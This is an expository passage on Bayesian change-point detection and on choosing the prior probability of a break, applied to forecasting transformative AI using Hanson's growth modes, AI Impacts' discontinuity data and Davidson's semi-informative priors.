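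In the 1960s the mathematician Albert Shiryaev found which rule for raising an alarm has the shortest average delay for a given limit on the probability of a false alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) describe his result in *Quickest Change Detection*. If the hazard is constant and we know how the data behave before and after the break, the best rule is to raise the alarm as soon as the posterior probability that a break has occurred reaches a fixed threshold. A threshold of 95% keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 5%.

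A rough formula for the delay follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of a break start near h, and every observation multiplies them by its likelihood ratio. On a logarithmic scale this is addition. After a break, each observation adds D on average, the *information per observation*, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old. The alarm comes when the total has climbed from ln h to the logarithm of the threshold odds:

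$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{threshold odds}) + \ln(1/h)}{D}$$

For normally distributed data whose average shifts by one standard deviation, D is 0.5. A threshold of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the delay is about 14 observations at a hazard of 1/50 and about 20 at a hazard of 1/1,000. The lower hazard therefore adds about six observations. If the shift is half a standard deviation, D is a quarter as large, and by the same formula the same change of hazard would add about 24.

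The formula overstates the delay. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations, with a shift of one standard deviation and a hazard of 1/100, the average delay was 8.9 observations at a threshold of 90% and 13.9 at 99%. The formula gives 13.6 and 18.4. One reason is that the odds have usually drifted above h by the time a break occurs. The formula is more accurate for the added delay from raising the threshold, giving 4.8 observations compared with 5.0 in the simulations.

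Engineers who only want a good alarm can often avoid the question of which hazard is right by tuning the threshold on data without a break, because the threshold can compensate for a wrong hazard. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, compared Shiryaev's rule at hazards of 1/50 and 1/1,000, with thresholds adjusted so that both versions would average 1,000 observations before a false alarm. The two versions performed similarly.

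Someone who wants to know how probable a break is can't use that remedy. If two people put the hazard at 1/50 and 1/1,000 a year, their log odds start about 3 apart. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of evidence about AI added 0.1 to the log odds of a break after one had occurred. The person with the lower estimate would reach any given level of confidence about thirty years after the other. If each year added 1, the lag would be about three years. How long an optimist and a pessimist can reasonably disagree therefore depends heavily on how informative the observations are.

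A high hazard can also produce a "detection" without any evidence. Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that when the observations carry little information compared with the hazard, the best rule approaches one that waits for a time set by the prior alone. At a hazard of 1/50 a year, the probability that at least one break has occurred passes 50% after 35 years even if the data are uninformative. Anyone who reports a rising probability of a break should therefore say how much of the rise is due to the passage of time alone.

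The opposite can happen when a break would soon end the record. Hanks and colleagues study a task in which a listener must report a change in the rate of clicks within a fixed time of the change, or the trial ends. If the trial is still running, any change must be recent, and they prove that clicks from before the response window have no effect on the probability of a change. They compare the listener to a deer that has to notice wolves before the wolves reach it. A similar argument would apply to any break that leads quickly to disaster, because people who are still keeping records can rule out an old one. The theorem requires that we already know the rate before the change, because old data still matter if we have to estimate it.

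### Run length zero

With a constant hazard h, the probability of run length zero never changes, so watching it cannot reveal a break. The second step of the recursion moves a fraction h of each run length's weight to run length zero and leaves 1 − h, whatever the observation was. After normalising, run length zero therefore has probability exactly h. A break shows up one step later, as weight on run length one, then on two, and so on.

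Youssef (2026), in *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*, found this problem in software for detecting attacks on computer networks. An earlier description of the software defined its alarm score as the probability of run length zero. Youssef fed it data whose average jumped by six standard deviations, with the hazard set to 0.001. The probability was 0.001 before the jump and never exceeded that value in the next fifty observations. Once the record passed 500 observations, the software began to cut off long run lengths before normalising, and the probability fluctuated, reaching as high as 1. The cut-off caused these fluctuations, so they are not reliable evidence about breaks.

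The remedy is to add up the probability on all short run lengths. In the machine example, after two breakdowns at a hazard of 1/100 and with the next split already made, run length zero has its usual 1%, while run lengths zero to two together have 53%. The cutoff for "short" depends on how quickly the user needs to know about a break. The sum is not always a good alarm. The software used run lengths up to five for part of its score, and on one stretch of real traffic that part tended to rank attacks below ordinary records.

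Some versions of the method count run length differently. *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (Agudelo-España, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) assigns the new observation to the new run, so the observation immediately affects the probability of run length zero. Readers need to check which convention each analysis uses before comparing numbers between analyses.

### Outliers

A single outlier can look like a break. Suppose the ten-year run with one event a year is followed by a year with twelve. With Gamma(1,1) priors, the probability of twelve events is about 1 in 36 million if the run continues and 1 in 8,192 if a new regime has begun. The Bayes factor is about 4,400 in favor of a break, so at a hazard of 1/100 the probability of a break rises to 98%.

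If the following year has one event, the probability of a break before the freak year is still about 80%. After five such years it is about 40%, and most of that comes from an odd pair of breaks, one just before the freak year and one just after. *Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) describes this pattern as a general trade-off between outliers and change points. The arithmetic is correct, but the model doesn't allow for a bad year within the same regime, so the freak year can only be an incredible coincidence or the start of a new regime.

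One response, used in the 2025 paper, is to choose a distribution with heavier tails, which makes extreme values more probable. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, argue that this barely helps when the data arrive one at a time. Heavier tails make an outlier more probable under both the old run and a fresh one, so the ratio of the two probabilities changes little.

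Knoblauch and colleagues changed the updating rule instead. Bayes' rule gives an observation more influence the further it lies from the model's prediction, but under their rule that influence rises at first and then falls, so very distant observations have little effect. For linear regression, they prove that with suitable settings a single outlier can never make the odds favour a break. On real data, their version cut the share of detected breaks that were false from more than 90% to zero. Altamirano and colleagues later made a faster robust version and tested it on the Dow Jones index on the day of the 2013 "Twitter flash crash", a brief plunge in share prices. The standard method found three breaks that day, while theirs found none.

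This protection delays the detection of a real break. If one extreme observation can never tip the odds, the user must wait for at least two observations after the break. The results are also no longer the posterior probabilities that Bayes' rule would give, so it is harder to tell how much of the answer comes from the prior.

Later observations usually show whether a surprising value was an outlier or a break. Chen and Wu (2025), in *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series*, model a short departure that returns to the old level as an anomaly and a lasting one as a break, and they give the return its own prior probability. This handles anomalies that span several observations as well as single outliers. But no method can distinguish an anomaly from a break before the data have had time to return. Someone who sees one astonishing year of AI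 progress can't yet know which it is, and which they think more likely in the meantime will depend largely on the hazard.

### Gradual change

The standard method assumes that the parameters stay fixed within each run, so it handles steady change badly. Suppose a series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation with every observation. After twenty observations, the average of the run lies about one standard deviation below the next value. A new run soon forecasts better than the old one, and the method reports a break. The new run's average then falls behind in the same way. The method therefore reports repeated breaks, at meaningless dates, in a series that has none.

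We can solve this problem by modelling the trend within each regime, if we know what form the trend takes. Yang and colleagues give each regime a slope and a repeating seasonal pattern, so that only a departure from the two combined counts as a break. They can do this because they look for one break at a time, which lets the new regime depend on the old one, whereas Adams and MacKay's recursion requires the regimes to be independent.

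Yang and colleagues applied Bagel to a week of requests for computer code sent to large language models on Microsoft's Azure service in 2024. The series was the models' average answer length in each five-minute interval. They used the first day to learn the normal pattern and set the threshold to give a 10% chance of a false alarm. They found three breaks over the next six days. The alarms came 7, 278 and 20 intervals (about 35 minutes, 23 hours and 100 minutes) after the estimated dates of the breaks. The first and third breaks changed the overall level as well as the daily pattern. The second mainly changed the daily pattern, and such a change takes much of a day to become visible. The true dates are unknown, so the delays are also estimates.

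Other methods let the parameters drift. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) treats the run length as one of several ways to represent change, and distinguishes gradual change, such as rising temperatures, from abrupt change, such as a price shock after major news. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) describes a hybrid that follows a single run length. Its parameters drift while the run continues and return to the prior when a break looks probable enough. This avoids fitting gradual change as a series of steps, but a model whose parameters drift quickly can also adjust to a real break without detecting it.

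The spacing of the data can also affect how abrupt a change looks. Chen and Wu simulated a series with a brief anomaly and a sudden break, then averaged it over blocks of five and ten observations. The averaging smoothed away the anomaly and made the break look like a gradual shift. Annual figures could hide an abrupt change in the same way, so a smooth annual series is not good evidence that the underlying change was smooth.

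### The next break

Agudelo-España and colleagues extended the method from detecting past breaks to predicting the next one. They showed that with a constant hazard h, the probability that exactly l more observations remain before the next break is h(1 − h)^l, whatever the data. The data can inform the forecast only if the hazard varies with the run length, as it does for a wearing bearing or for the regular slow waves of sleep that they studied. Someone who assumes a constant hazard for breaks in the history of technology may detect a new regime with this method once it has begun, but will get no warning beforehand.

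## Choosing the prior probability of a break

The hazard in Adams and MacKay's recursion and the break prior used with a Bayes factor express the same judgement about how likely a break is. The hazard is the probability of a break in a single period, and the break prior is the probability of a break over the whole window.

### From a yearly hazard to a window

If the hazard is h a year, one year passes without a break with probability 1 − h, and T years pass without one with probability (1 − h)^T. The break prior for the window is therefore

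$$P(B) = 1-(1-h)^{T}$$

A hazard of 0.1% a year gives a prior probability of about 7% that a break occurs within 75 years, and a hazard of 2% a year gives about 78%. Seventy-five years runs to about 2100, the horizon of the forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues collected. The choice between two yearly figures that many people would call low can therefore determine whether a break by 2100 is unlikely or expected.

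Multiplying the hazard by the number of years approximates the probability of a break well only when the result is small. It gives 7.5% for the lower hazard but 150% for the higher one.

The formula can also convert a probability into a hazard. A 50% chance of a break by 2100 implies a constant hazard of about 0.9% a year, and a 10% chance implies about 0.14%. This is useful for checking whether a constant hazard fits someone's stated opinion. It does not fit the opinion of someone who gives a 50% chance by 2100 but thinks the break will most likely come within ten years, because it would put only about 9% on the first ten years.

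People who are unsure of the hazard should average the window probabilities rather than the hazards. Suppose someone thinks hazards of 0.1% and 2% a year are equally likely. These hazards give a 7% and a 78% probability of a break within the window, which average to a prior of about 43%. Averaging the hazards first, to 1.05% a year, would give 55%. That is too high because at a hazard of 2%, a break has probably already happened before the later years of the window, so those years add little.

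The same expression determines how much a long forecast depends on the present regime. In *An Alternative Bayesian Approach to Structural Breaks in Time Series Models* (van den Hauwe, Paap and van Dijk, 2011), every break replaces the current parameters with new ones drawn from a fixed prior distribution. A forecast T periods ahead then gives weight (1 − h)^T to what we know about the current parameters and the remaining weight to that prior. At a hazard of 2% a year, the present regime gets only 22% of the weight in a 75-year forecast. A forecaster who believes in such a hazard should probably spend more effort estimating the post-break rate than measuring today's rate more exactly.

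### Constant, rising or falling

With a constant hazard h, a regime lasts exactly d periods with probability h(1 − h)^(d−1). Koop and Potter object that this makes a regime most likely to end in its first period, next most likely in its second, and so on. In other work they let the length of a regime follow a Poisson distribution, which clusters the lengths around an average.

Van den Hauwe and colleagues defend the constant hazard. First, when h is small, it favours short regimes only slightly. At a hazard of 1% a year, a regime of exactly 50 years is still 61% as probable as a regime of exactly one year. Second, Poisson lengths have a drawback too, because they eventually make a break almost certain just because the regime has outlived its average. If regimes last 100 years on average, the hazard is negligible in year 50, about 8% in year 100 and about 20% in year 120. They see no theoretical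 or empirical reason to expect breaks in economic series to follow this pattern, and the same seems true of the history of technology.

A hazard can also rise for reasons unrelated to the age of the regime. Someone may think that each advance in AI makes a break more likely, or that each year of safety work makes a harmful one less likely. The window formula then multiplies the separate years:

$$P(B)=1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

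The table compares two constant hazards with two that start at the same values and then change. The doubling and halving times are invented.

| Hazard | Break prior, next 25 years | Break prior, next 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year throughout | 2.5% | 7% |
| 0.1%, doubling every 15 years | 4.5% | 48% |
| 2% a year throughout | 40% | 78% |
| 2%, halving every 15 years | 26% | 35% |

Over 75 years, the shape of the hazard matters about as much as its starting value. The falling and rising hazards give fairly similar totals, but three-quarters of the falling hazard's total comes in the first 25 years, compared with less than a tenth of the rising hazard's. Two people who nearly agree on the probability of a break over the full 75 years can therefore differ by a factor of six on the first 25.

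A constant hazard can look like a falling one when its value is uncertain. For the person who gives equal weight to 0.1% and 2% a year, 25 years without a break raise the probability of the lower figure to 62% and reduce the average hazard from 1.05% to 0.83%. The average falls even if the world has become no safer, because 25 years without a break are more probable at the lower hazard.

Van den Hauwe and colleagues also suggest linking the hazard to other measured variables. For AI, an analyst could link it to computing power, for example, instead of to the calendar. Decades with little computing power and no break would then provide little evidence about the hazard today, but the analyst would have to choose the strength of the link with hardly any past breaks to base that choice on.

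### Flat priors that favour a break

The tilt that Koop and Potter found in the flat prior for two breaks can be calculated exactly. In a record of T periods, that prior gives the first break, τ₁, the same probability on each of T − 2 dates and then spreads the second, τ₂, evenly over the dates that remain. Adding up over all the possible first dates gives

$$P(\tau_2=j)=\frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{i=2}^{j}\frac{1}{T-i},\qquad j=2,\dots,T-1$$

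Each later date adds another term to the sum, so the probability rises with each date. In a record of 100 periods, the second break has a probability of about 0.01% on its earliest possible date, 0.7% on date 50 and 5.3% on its last possible date. The last ten dates together account for 33% of the probability.

Some of that tilt is harmless, because the second of two breaks must come after the first. Even if every pair of dates were equally probable, the second break would have a 19% chance of falling in the last ten dates. The rest of the tilt comes from choosing the dates in sequence. When the first break falls late, only a few dates remain for the second, so each gets a large share of the probability.

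Koop and Potter's remedy, which lets the second break fall after the record ends, gives it T − 2 possible dates wherever the first one falls:

$$P(\tau_2\mid\tau_1)=\frac{1}{T-2},\qquad \tau_2=\tau_1+1,\dots,\tau_1+T-2$$

Within the record, the resulting prior for the second date, taken alone, equals (j − 1)/(T − 2)². This rises linearly with j, so they are not quite right to describe it as uniform too. But every pair of dates inside the record now has the same weight, which removes the excess. In a record of 100 periods, the prior puts about half its probability on a second break after the record ends.

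The general version lets each regime last up to c times the length of the record. When c is 1 or more, the probability that the first break falls inside the record is roughly 1/c, so the prior probability of a break is about 50% at c = 2 and close to 100% at c = 1. Even a prior that is flat over dates must include a probability that a break happened at all, and here that probability is set by c, which looks like a merely technical setting.

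Koop and Potter first tested these priors on 100 simulated observations with no break, in which each value depended on the previous one with a coefficient of 0.5. The estimated coefficient fell below 0.2 by the end of the record when they required one break within it, but stayed close to 0.5 when they allowed the break to fall outside the record, with c = 2.

They then analysed the growth of US gross domestic product (GDP) from 1947 to 2006. Growth became much steadier in the early 1980s, a change that economists call the Great Moderation. The table gives each model's log marginal likelihood (natural log) and its forecast for the next quarter.

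| Model | Log marginal likelihood | Forecast growth (%) | Standard deviation of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | −327.75 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| One break | −302.60 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Exactly two breaks, flat in sequence | −305.90 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Up to two breaks, second may fall outside | −303.05 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The Bayes factor for one break over none is about 80 billion, so the conclusion that the Great Moderation happened does not depend on the prior, but the forecast does. An analyst who assumed exactly two breaks would get a forecast standard deviation about a quarter larger than one who allowed up to two, because assuming two leaves some probability on a break just before the forecast begins. When up to two breaks were allowed, the probability that the second lay outside the record was 96.5%. The data also favour one break over exactly two by a factor of about 27, but an analyst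 who has fixed the number at two never makes that comparison.

The coal-mining record gives a starker example. Koop and Potter used Siddhartha Chib's 1998 model, which has a constant but unknown hazard, and followed his choice of prior. On its own, this prior implies only about a 24% chance that the first regime ends within 110 years. But Chib's model requires exactly one break in the 112-year record, so it assigns the remaining 76% to the last possible date.

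With one break, the choice of prior hardly matters, because the fall in explosions around 1890 is so clear. With two breaks, the posterior for the date of the second has a huge spike at the end of the record. When the one-break and two-break models are averaged, Chib's prior gives a probability of more than a third that the next year has two or more disasters. The flat priors give about a fifth, and the record supports them slightly better. The seemingly minor choice of Chib's prior over the flat ones therefore raises the forecast probability by more than half, even in a data set that statisticians regard as an easy case.

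The bias is largest at the end of a record, where anyone asking whether AI has just started a new regime has to look. Before accepting such a model's estimate of a recent break, a reader should check whether the analyst allowed for the possibility of no break.

### Learning the hazard from past breaks

Instead of fixing the hazard, an analyst can estimate it from how often breaks have come before. The usual prior for an unknown probability is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b) and acts roughly like an earlier record with a breaks and b periods without one. After k breaks in n further periods, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the estimated hazard is

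$$E[h\mid k,n]=\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

Setting a and b to 1 makes every hazard between 0 and 1 equally probable beforehand. The estimate is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. It is attractive because it gives a sensible-looking answer even when no break has ever occurred. After 100 years without a break, it gives 1/102, or just under 1% a year, while the raw frequency would give zero.

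But Laplace's prior is far from neutral about breaks. Before any data, it implies an average hazard of 50% a year and a probability of about 99% that at least one break comes within 75 years. After 75 years without a break, it still gives a 50% chance of one in the next 75. An optimist could fairly object that this rule starts from a high rate of breaks and relies on the record to lower it.

Suppose there has been one break in 200 years. The table compares the results under three priors. The last column averages the window formula over the whole posterior distribution of the hazard.

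| Prior | 75-year break prior before the record | Estimated hazard after it | 75-year break prior after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), Laplace's rule | 99% | 0.99% a year | 47% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 43% | 0.67% a year | 36% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 7% | 0.17% a year | 11% |

Two centuries of data bring the three answers much closer together, but the highest is still four times the lowest. With ten breaks in 2,000 years, at the same frequency, the first and third priors would give 33% and 24%. The number of breaks in the data limits how much anyone can learn about their probability, and for rare breaks that number is small almost by definition.

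Van den Hauwe and colleagues allow the analyst either to fix the hazard, by dividing the expected number of breaks by the length of the record, or to give it a Beta prior. They warn that a Beta prior can lead to overfitting because neither the hazard nor the number of breaks is fixed. The model can then fit noise as a series of breaks, which raises the estimated hazard. Concentrating the Beta prior on small values reduces this risk but makes the results depend more on the prior.

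The Beta formula requires the number of past breaks, which we seldom know while the data are still arriving. *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2010) extends the online method to infer the hazard and the breaks together. The basic idea is to keep a probability for each number of past breaks as well as for each run length, and to apply the Beta formula separately to each number of breaks.

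For example, suppose the hazard has a Beta(1, 99) prior and, after 100 periods of data, one break and no break are equally probable. The estimated hazard is 2/200 if there was one break and 1/200 if there was none, so the hazard for the next period is the average, 0.75%. If later data make the break more probable, the hazard moves towards 1%, and the method becomes a little quicker to recognise the next break.

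Wilson and colleagues also allow the hazard to change over time. They report that the method identifies breaks effectively in simulated and real data with complicated hazards, and they propose it as a standard for judging how well people and animals respond to changing conditions. *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating* uses a similar learning model for a task in which listeners predict whether the next tone will come from the left or the right. In this model, the hazard has a fixed probability K of changing between trials, and each new value comes from the Beta prior.

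This removes the need to choose a hazard, but the analyst must then choose K and the Beta prior. That is worthwhile in an experiment with hundreds of tones, because the data soon outweigh both choices. It is less worthwhile for a history with one or two breaks, where the analyst has mostly replaced a guess about the hazard with guesses about K and the Beta prior.

### How people judge a change unaided

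Most people who argue about AI have never written down a hazard, so it helps to know how well people use one without calculating. Massey and Wu (2005) tested this with coloured balls in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. Each trial began with an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer had a fixed chance of switching permanently to a mostly blue urn. Forty people at the University of Chicago saw ten balls in each trial and, after each ball, gave the probability that the switch had happened. They earned more money for more accurate answers.

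The experimenters told participants everything they needed to calculate an exact answer. The hazard was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per draw. The urns ranged from similar, with 60% of one colour and 40% of the other, to very different, with 90% and 10%. These settings should strongly affect the answer. If the first two balls are blue, Bayes' rule gives a 17% probability of a switch when the hazard is 5% and the urns are similar, and about 96% when the hazard is 20% and the urns are very different.

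Massey and Wu predicted *system neglect*, meaning that people respond mainly to the balls they see and too little to the process that produces them. People would then overreact, relative to Bayes' rule, in stable settings with noisy signals and underreact in unstable settings with precise ones. The results fit this pattern, except that participants overreacted in only one of the twelve settings. In the least stable and most precise setting, a blue ball raised the median estimate by 12 percentage points when it should have raised it by 23. Participants also underreacted in the most stable and noisiest setting, but by much less, with a rise of 2 points instead of 6.

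Overreaction was clearer in a different task, in which 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They changed their predictions 42% more often than an ideal predictor would have. An ideal predictor changes when the probability of a switch reaches 50%. In the most stable and noisiest setting, the students first predicted blue when that probability was only 11% on average, while in the least stable and most precise setting they waited until it was 90%. The 90% somewhat exaggerates the delay, because a single blue ball in that setting takes the ideal predictor's estimate past 50% to about 75%, but the 11% is not distorted in this way.

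Mistakes in using the probability scale could cause part of this pattern, since someone whose correct answer is close to 100% can only err downwards. Massey and Wu tested this by choosing sequences for which the correct final answer was about 40%, 50% or 60% in every setting. The pattern remained, and 29 of the 32 participants showed it in most comparisons.

Practice helps only a little. In *Learning to Detect Change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) gave 240 people twenty trials each with the same hazard and urns, and showed them after each trial when the switch had come. Average earnings, as a share of what Bayes' rule would have earned, rose from 84% in the first four trials to 87% in the last four. System neglect was strongest at the start but persisted to the end. Li and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen that found the same tendency with signals and changes that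 varied continuously.

The most recent replication, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026), shows the size of the error most clearly. Thirty people did the task in a brain scanner, and the researchers estimated the hazard that each person's answers implied. On average, participants treated a hazard of 1% as if it were 3.7% and a hazard of 10% as if it were 6.5%. Over ten draws, the prior probability of a break is 10% and 65% under the true hazards, but 31% and 49% under the implied ones. People who distorted the hazard most were not especially likely to distort the strength of the signals, so the two errors seem to be separate. George Wu is an author of all three of these studies, so the 2011 work by another team is more valuable than its brief mention suggests.

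Both camps in the AI dispute could cite these findings. A sceptic who thinks technology is a stable process with noisy signals would expect people to overreact to impressive AI systems, while a pessimist who thinks the process is unstable and the signals clear would expect them to underreact. The experiments don't show which description fits AI, because choosing between them already involves a judgement about how likely a break is.

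These experiments give both sides a reason to distrust a hazard chosen by intuition. Participants treated low hazards as higher than they were and high ones as lower, even when the correct number was on the screen. None of the experiments used a hazard below 1% a period, so we do not know how people treat one around 0.1% a year. If the pattern continues at lower hazards, people inflate it by more than the factor of 3.7 that Wang and colleagues found at 1%.

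## Estimating the chance of a break from past breaks

An analyst can base the prior probability of a break on how often comparable regimes have ended. The estimate depends on what the analyst counts as a break and what they divide the count by. Defensible choices give a chance of a break within 75 years anywhere from under 2% to almost 50%.

### Three modes of economic growth

The longest record comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which describes world output over two million years as a series of growth modes. In each mode, the economy doubles at regular intervals. Hanson fitted the model to 54 estimates of output. The older estimates come from population figures, because most people lived near subsistence and output grew roughly in line with population. His preferred version has three modes.

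| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Two transitions in the roughly 10,000 years since people began to farm give a hazard of 0.02% a year, or a break prior of 1.5% over 75 years. The estimate depends on where the record starts. The start of farming is itself one of the two transitions, so a record starting just after it would include only one and give half the hazard. A record starting with the first hunters would give a hazard of about one in a million a year.

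We can also measure the time between transitions in doublings of the economy. Hunting and farming together lasted 16.5 doublings, and industry had added 9.2 by 2000. Two transitions in 25.7 doublings give a hazard of 7.8% per doubling. The economy now doubles every 15 years by Hanson's figure, or every 23 years at 3% growth, so the next 75 years contain between three and five doublings. The prior probability of a break in that period is then between 23% and 33%, at least fifteen times the estimate from the same two transitions measured in calendar years.

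The two answers differ so much because a hazard that is constant on one clock can't be constant on the other. On the calendar clock, a year in which a few thousand people hunted with stone tools was as likely to start a new mode as 2026 is. On the doubling clock, the last two decades count for about as much as 224,000 years of hunting. Hanson's suggested reasons for preferring the doubling clock are that a new mode may need an economy of some minimum size, or that a larger economy may give people more chances to discover one. This seems plausible, since far more people look for new technologies now than in the Stone Age, but it doesn't show that doublings of output are the right unit. Hanson later noted in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that similar numbers of people have lived in each of the three eras, so a clock that counted people would give them roughly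 equal lengths.

### Checking the doubling counts

Dividing the time each mode was dominant by its doubling time reproduces Hanson's figures for hunting and farming. Hunting dominated for about 1,995,000 years, or 8.9 doubling times, and farming for about 6,900 years, or 7.6 doubling times. His figure for industry instead compares output in 2000 with what the older modes would have produced on their own. Industry doesn't become dominant in his model until 2020, so the same division would give it no doublings by 2000.

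He forecasts the next transition on both bases, assuming that industry ends after as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did. His way of counting gives 1976 or 1996, and starting the count when industry becomes dominant gives 2067 or 2075. The two earlier dates had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000, and at 3% growth the economy has doubled once more since then. This could mean that a new mode is overdue, or equally that modes don't end after a fixed number of doublings, and two completed modes are too few to tell which is right.

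Hanson's model of the industrial mode also overestimates recent growth. When the old and new parts of his economy are equal, total output grows at the average of their two rates, which for 2020 is about 5.5% a year. Actual growth has been closer to 3%. Hanson did warn about this kind of error. When he refitted the model using only data up to 1900, it put industry's dominance in about 2060 instead of 2020, and he concluded that the model's dates were less reliable than its growth rates.

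Each growth mode in Hanson's model grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. A similar acceleration from the model's doubling time of 6.3 years would give an economy that doubles every one to three weeks. Econlib (2008) quotes a later article in which Hanson expects growth to speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, so that an economy now doubling in about 15 years would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, but starting from 6.3 years gives roughly the range he states.

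### Other ways to divide the same history

Other economists find different breaks. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage, and that this amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Three breaks in 373 years give a hazard of 0.8% a year and a break prior of 45% over 75 years. Without the first break, which opens the record, the prior falls to 33%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, with its single break in three centuries, implies 20%. An update by Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), *Is Growth Additive?*, again finds that the data favour additive growth, even when the analyst starts by thinking it unlikely.

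These breaks are much smaller than Hanson's, though. The one around 1930 changed the amount by which productivity rose each year, which is a far smaller change than the invention of farming. Counting mild breaks gives a high frequency, but only of mild breaks, so 45% is not a suitable prior for the kind of break that pessimists fear.

A hyperbolic model can also describe the same history with no breaks. In this model, the growth rate rises as the economy or population grows, so farming and industry are stages of one accelerating process. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population in 1960, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Hanson fitted one to world output, and it reached infinity in 2004. His curve missed the data by 10% on average, compared with 1.7% for his three modes. But as with the coal mines, the number of breaks depends on which steady trend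 the analyst allows as the alternative.

In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts applied a stricter test, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano had proposed for judging how suddenly AI takes off. A takeoff is slow if the economy completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year or, more generally, doubles in 4n years before it first doubles in n. AI Impacts concluded that world output has failed this test only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, probably, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. World output passed the test during the Industrial Revolution, and by this measure there has been no sudden takeoff in the past 5,000 years. Hanson counts one transition in that period, and Philippon counts three.

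### Jumps in particular technologies

World output has very few breaks to count, so AI Impacts also looked at individual technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised substantially in 2020) measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivered at once. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

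The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years of progress, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. Twelve trends (32%) had a jump of more than a hundred years that was also robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure unmistakable. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. For example, nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive.

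AI Impacts looked for jumps using its own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions (for which it offered a bounty), then picked measures related to the candidates it found. Its result therefore doesn't mean that a third of technologies progress in jumps. AI Impacts describes the result as something like an upper bound on how common jumps are in general, though it also covered some trends for only short periods and may have missed a few jumps.

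The frequency of past jumps also depends heavily on what is measured. AI Impacts found jumps in 13 of 16 trends for a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in only 2 of 6 trends that came close to measuring what the product was for. Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective. In the two AI cases, neither the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012 nor the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 produced a jump of more than ten years. Jumps in ship size or tower height are therefore weaker evidence for a jump in how useful AI is.

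On average, each trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which makes the chance of one within 75 years about 7%. If progress returns to its old rate after a jump, that rate still forecasts well from the new level, so the jump does not count as a break here. Marked changes in the rate of progress are better models for a break than jumps like the Eiffel Tower, but AI Impacts reports fewer of them, only a handful. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it, and records for flight airspeed rose by 16 miles per hour a year before 1956 and by 129 afterwards.

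Whether some of the jumps count as jumps depends on the trend we assume. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships made eleven jumps of more than ten years of expected progress between 1637 and 1876 if we assume a linear or exponential trend, and none if we assume a hyperbolic one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the default chance of a large jump quite low, and calls the arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

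### The first-trial probability

AGI has never arrived, so its probability can't be estimated from how often it has occurred. Tom Davidson considers what to believe in such a case in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treats each year since 1956, when AI research began in earnest, as a trial that failed to produce AGI.

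Laplace's rule would give the first of those trials a 50% chance of success, which Davidson rejects as implausibly high. He replaces it with a *first-trial probability*, the chance someone should have given to success in the first year of research. If this is 1/X, and n years have since failed, his usual settings give the following chance of AGI within the next m years:

$$P(\text{AGI within } m \text{ years}) = \frac{m}{X-1+n+m}$$

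With X = 300 and 65 failed years up to the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/380, or about 4%.

Davidson favours a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He reached this range by comparing AGI with four kinds of event:

- For ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, he listed 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. After adjusting for the bias in a list of successes, he suggests about 1/300. He considers this the most relevant comparison.
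- Scientists are trying to build several transformative technologies at once, and most will not arrive within a decade. That suggests a figure below 1/100.
- If history contains two transformative developments, and their chance in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, AGI should be below 1/130.
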